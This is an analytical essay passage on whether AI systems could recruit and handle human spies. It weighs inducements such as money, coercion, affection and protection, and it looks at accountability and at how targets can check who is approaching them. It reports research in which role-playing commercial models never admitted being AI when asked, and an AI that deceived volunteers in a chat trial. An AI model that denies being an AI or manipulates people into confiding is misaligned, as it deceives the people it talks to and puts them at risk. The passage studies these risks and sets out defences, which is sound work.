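Protection is the hardest inducement for an AI acting alone to provide. Software can advise a source about danger, but to rescue Oleg Gordievsky, MI6 officers had to drive him across a border with the Prime Minister's approval. He then needed a house and an assumed name. A source cannot test a rescue before he needs it, so he has to trust whoever offers it.

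An AI might buy a ticket or hire a driver, but the driver could go to the police. Only a state can grant asylum, citizenship or a new legal identity, so an AI would need a state's backing or human allies with influence over one. If it worked for MI6, it could relay whatever MI6 offers, but the source would then be trusting MI6 rather than the AI.

The RASCLS principles also differ in how much they depend on a believable human patron. Commitment and consistency depends least on one, because the pressure comes from what the source has already done. Scarcity needs only a believable deadline. Software can deliver the favours behind reciprocation, but people may not feel indebted to something they know is a program. Liking has the same difficulties as affection. Social proof could become easier to fake. SCSP imagines one AI system playing a whole cast of characters, some of whom could pose as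 contented sources.

Advice carries slightly less authority when people think it comes from a machine. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, about 1,050 people rated medical advice as slightly more reliable when its label named a human author than when it named an AI. Advice labelled as the joint work of a human and an AI did no better than advice labelled as the AI's alone.

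The table compares the six inducements.

| Inducement | Can it arrive without a person? | What can the source check? | What helped it last in the cases? | Need for a believable patron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Yes | Cash received, but not money held for him | Regular payment, sometimes with trust in savings | Low for cash, high for savings |
| Conviction | The arguments can, but someone must use the secrets | Public events, but seldom the effect of his reports | Belief that a state would act on the information | High |
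| Coercion | Yes, except for a threat of arrest | Sometimes the evidence, but not the number of copies | Fear, the source's own crimes, and some kindness and money | Low at first, higher over time |
| Recognition | Yes, in writing | That praise has arrived, but not who else shares it | Respect for whoever gave it | High |
| Affection | Messages can, but time together cannot | Very little | Belief that another person cared | High |
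| Protection | Only advice can | Very little until he needs it | Trust in the service | Very high |

### An AI that passes for human

An AI that poses as a human officer borrows the credibility of the person and organisation it claims to represent. In SPYSCAPE's *Peter Warmka & the Brave New World of AI*, Warmka, a former CIA officer, predicts that avatars will build relationships with targets online and potentially recruit them without any human contact. SCSP imagines an AI on a video call, with a computer-generated face that smiles, nods and answers in real time.

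Asking a stranger whether they are an AI is the simplest check, but it doesn't work very well. Gressel and colleagues gave three commercial models from 2024 and 2025 a human character to play, then asked each model five such questions 20 times. None ever admitted to being an AI, although newer models may behave differently. During the WhatsApp trial, the AI sometimes made obvious mistakes, such as forgetting a volunteer's name, but the volunteers readily accepted its apology for being forgetful.

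Human handlers have also managed sources through a screen for long periods. *Cyber-enabled tradecraft and contemporary espionage* (Cunliffe, 2023) cites a Chinese state media report that a foreign operative recruited a low-level source called Li online and ran him for several years through QQ, a Chinese messaging service. If the report is accurate, Li would have found it hard to tell a person from a capable program. But Li went to prison for ten years, and the operative's old messages reportedly led the authorities to about 40 other suspected spies.

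Kyle Cunliffe, an intelligence scholar, thinks that trust between a source and an officer develops best face to face. In Russia or China, an unexpected online approach can frighten the target, who knows that the security services watch the internet. The recruiting service also can't easily tell whether the person replying is the target or a counterintelligence officer using his account. Cunliffe is writing about senior officials in the two hardest countries for Western services, and he accepts that online methods are more useful elsewhere.

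Richard Moore, the former head of MI6, went further in a speech that SCSP quotes, calling the bond that lets one person confide in another "uniquely stubbornly human". The volunteers who confided in Gressel's AI are evidence against this, at least for small confidences and while people think they are talking to a person.

Mulligan makes a better argument, that persuasive AI may make people trust all online messages less. He imagines a woman who receives a message while trying to decide whether something is true. Part of the message reflects the facts and part is pure persuasion, but she can't separate the two. As AI gets better at tailoring the persuasive part to her, she should let such messages influence her less. It may therefore become rational for people to put less trust in anything they don't hear in person. Mulligan rejects the hope that AI writing will always sound recognisably non-human.

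This is an argument about how people ought to reason, and Gressel's volunteers didn't reason that way. They also had little to lose, while a source who faces prison has a much stronger reason to demand proof. When the researchers told the volunteers that one of their two partners was an AI, 20 of the 22 identified it, compared with about 11 expected from guessing. The researchers attributed this to hindsight. Even so, one outside warning might end a deception that the recruiter needs to keep up for years.

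Insisting on a meeting would expose some AI recruiters, but not all. Mulligan writes that officers can already receive AI advice through a hidden earpiece during a conversation. Meeting a person also doesn't prove whom that person works for, which matters more to a source than whether a human wrote the messages. The people who deceived Earl Pitts, the Myerses and Rocha were from the FBI or working with it.

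A source does not always need a visible handler, as Hanssen's letters and Ana Montes's radio messages show. But both spies knew which state was contacting them. A program could probably have written the KGB's later letters to Hanssen, as long as the KGB still collected his documents and left him money.

### An AI known to be one

An AI that is open about being an AI can't be exposed as one, but it also can't rely on a human officer's credibility. Studies of empathy offer some indirect evidence on whether a source would take its praise as recognition. *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* describes an experiment in which an AI wrote every reply and the researchers randomly labelled the replies as human or AI. People rated the replies labelled human as more empathetic, but less so if they suspected that an AI had edited them. The paper's own study found that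 people tend to choose human empathy over AI empathy.

Interviews in *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes* (October 2026) suggest a reason. Almost all the participants thought chatbots had been programmed to imitate empathy. Most thought the main difference between chatbot and human empathy was whether the speaker shared their feelings and really cared about them.

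Some evidence points the other way. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* cites an experiment in which people felt equally heard by human and AI replies when both were accurately labeled. In another experiment, people benefited from talking about their feelings for 25 minutes whether or not they thought the listener was human.

*Do you feel like (A)I feel?* objects to judging empathy only by the recipient's attitude, because a parent's empathy has value even if the child does not recognise it, and because attitudes towards AI could change. This may be true of empathy, but it doesn't help a recruiter much, since praise keeps a source working only if he thinks it is worth having.

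Comfort is also different from recognition. Hanssen wanted admiration from professionals who understood what he had done. An AI speaking openly for the CIA could pass on such recognition, for example by telling a source that the director had read his report. The AI's own praise would mean less to anyone who assumed it praised everybody, though some people might still value it if they respected its judgment of their work.

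People could perhaps treat an AI as a cause to serve. Jaswant Singh Chail expected to be with his chatbot after death, and a lawsuit alleges that Jonathan Gavalas tried to free his chatbot from captivity. Someone who believed that an AI was conscious and mistreated, or that it would govern better than people do, might steal secrets for it without pay, as the Myerses did for Cuba.

A source loyal to an AI, however, would have trouble knowing what he was loyal to, because a company can alter the model, replace it or switch it off. Chail's chatbot contradicted itself within two weeks. States change too, but when Montes lost her first cause, her handlers and the Cuban government were still there. An AI's followers would also want evidence that it could use the secrets they gave it.

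Neither Chail's case nor the Gavalas lawsuit shows that a mentally stable person would work patiently for an AI for years. A few people may well be willing to spy for an AI they believe in, but there is no evidence yet about how long they would keep doing it.

### Who would answer for its promises

SCSP writes that a service has a moral duty to the people who spy for it. It should train them, avoid pushing them into extreme danger, get them or their families out if exposure is near, honour promises of money or asylum, and never promise what it can't deliver. An AI talking to hundreds of people could make many promises the service can't keep before anybody noticed.

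SCSP asks whether the programmer, the supervising officer or the head of the agency would be responsible if an AI recruited a source whom the other side then caught and executed. It proposes putting a named official in charge of each AI operation. The law would treat the AI as part of the agency, and that official would answer to Congress or an internal review if something went wrong.

This is a sensible way to assign blame inside a government, but it gives the source no new rights. American courts already refuse to enforce human officers' promises to spies. A source the service had abandoned abroad would also struggle to complain to Congress.

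An AI might keep track of promises better than a series of human handlers. SCSP wants the agency to keep every message an AI sends, so an official could look up the exact words years later. That could help people like the couple in *Tenet v. Doe*, who had only a general phrase about lifelong security. But the agency would hold the record and could refuse to produce it. Such records are also dangerous if the other side finds them, as Li's case showed.

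No one would be accountable for promises made by an AI acting alone. The AI might keep them if it controlled enough money, but a disappointed source could not appeal to a director or minister. The AI would also have less of a reputation to protect than a government, since it could easily change its name.

### Checking who is asking

Software is unlikely to warn people that a friendly stranger is dangerous. Gressel and colleagues tested three content filters on 250 simulated conversations in which a scammer built up a victim's trust. The filters flagged some, but only because they misclassified innocent remarks. Most of the exchanges were just friendly, and the filters could not predict what the scammer would ask for later.

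A better check is to ask the organisation that the stranger claims to represent whether it knows him. It is safer to look up its telephone number independently, because a number supplied by the stranger may lead to an accomplice or another program. SCSP reports that in 2024 Israel's security service, Shin Bet, exposed Iranian operatives who had posed online as Israelis, some as job recruiters in Haifa and Jerusalem. A call to the supposed employer might have exposed some of them.

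A stranger's claim to come from a secret service is hard to check because such services rarely confirm who their officers are. It is safer for the person approached to report the contact to security staff, and they can do so without first working out whether the stranger is a spy, a fraudster or an AI.

Public warnings may encourage people to report. China runs campaigns warning about friendly foreigners who recruit spies online. Cunliffe thinks these may make people more likely to refuse, though he does not measure the effect. He also describes an American diplomat who reported a Russian operative's attempt to apply pressure by email. American officials replied in the diplomat's name and arranged their own meeting with the Russian. The diplomat presumably expected their help, while Vassall did not expect help from his embassy.

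A safe place to report threats therefore has to protect people from punishment for the secret being used to threaten them. People should also be able to report early mistakes like Fondren's and Bergersen's there without automatically losing their careers. Forgiveness can't be promised to everyone who has knowingly passed on secrets, so the rules should state clearly where protection ends.

AI makes early reports more valuable, because the same system may be in contact with hundreds of other people, and one report could help warn them. But the imprisoned spies in Project Slammer said even asking how to come forward had seemed too risky. Employers should therefore publish the rules in advance and let staff ask about them anonymously.
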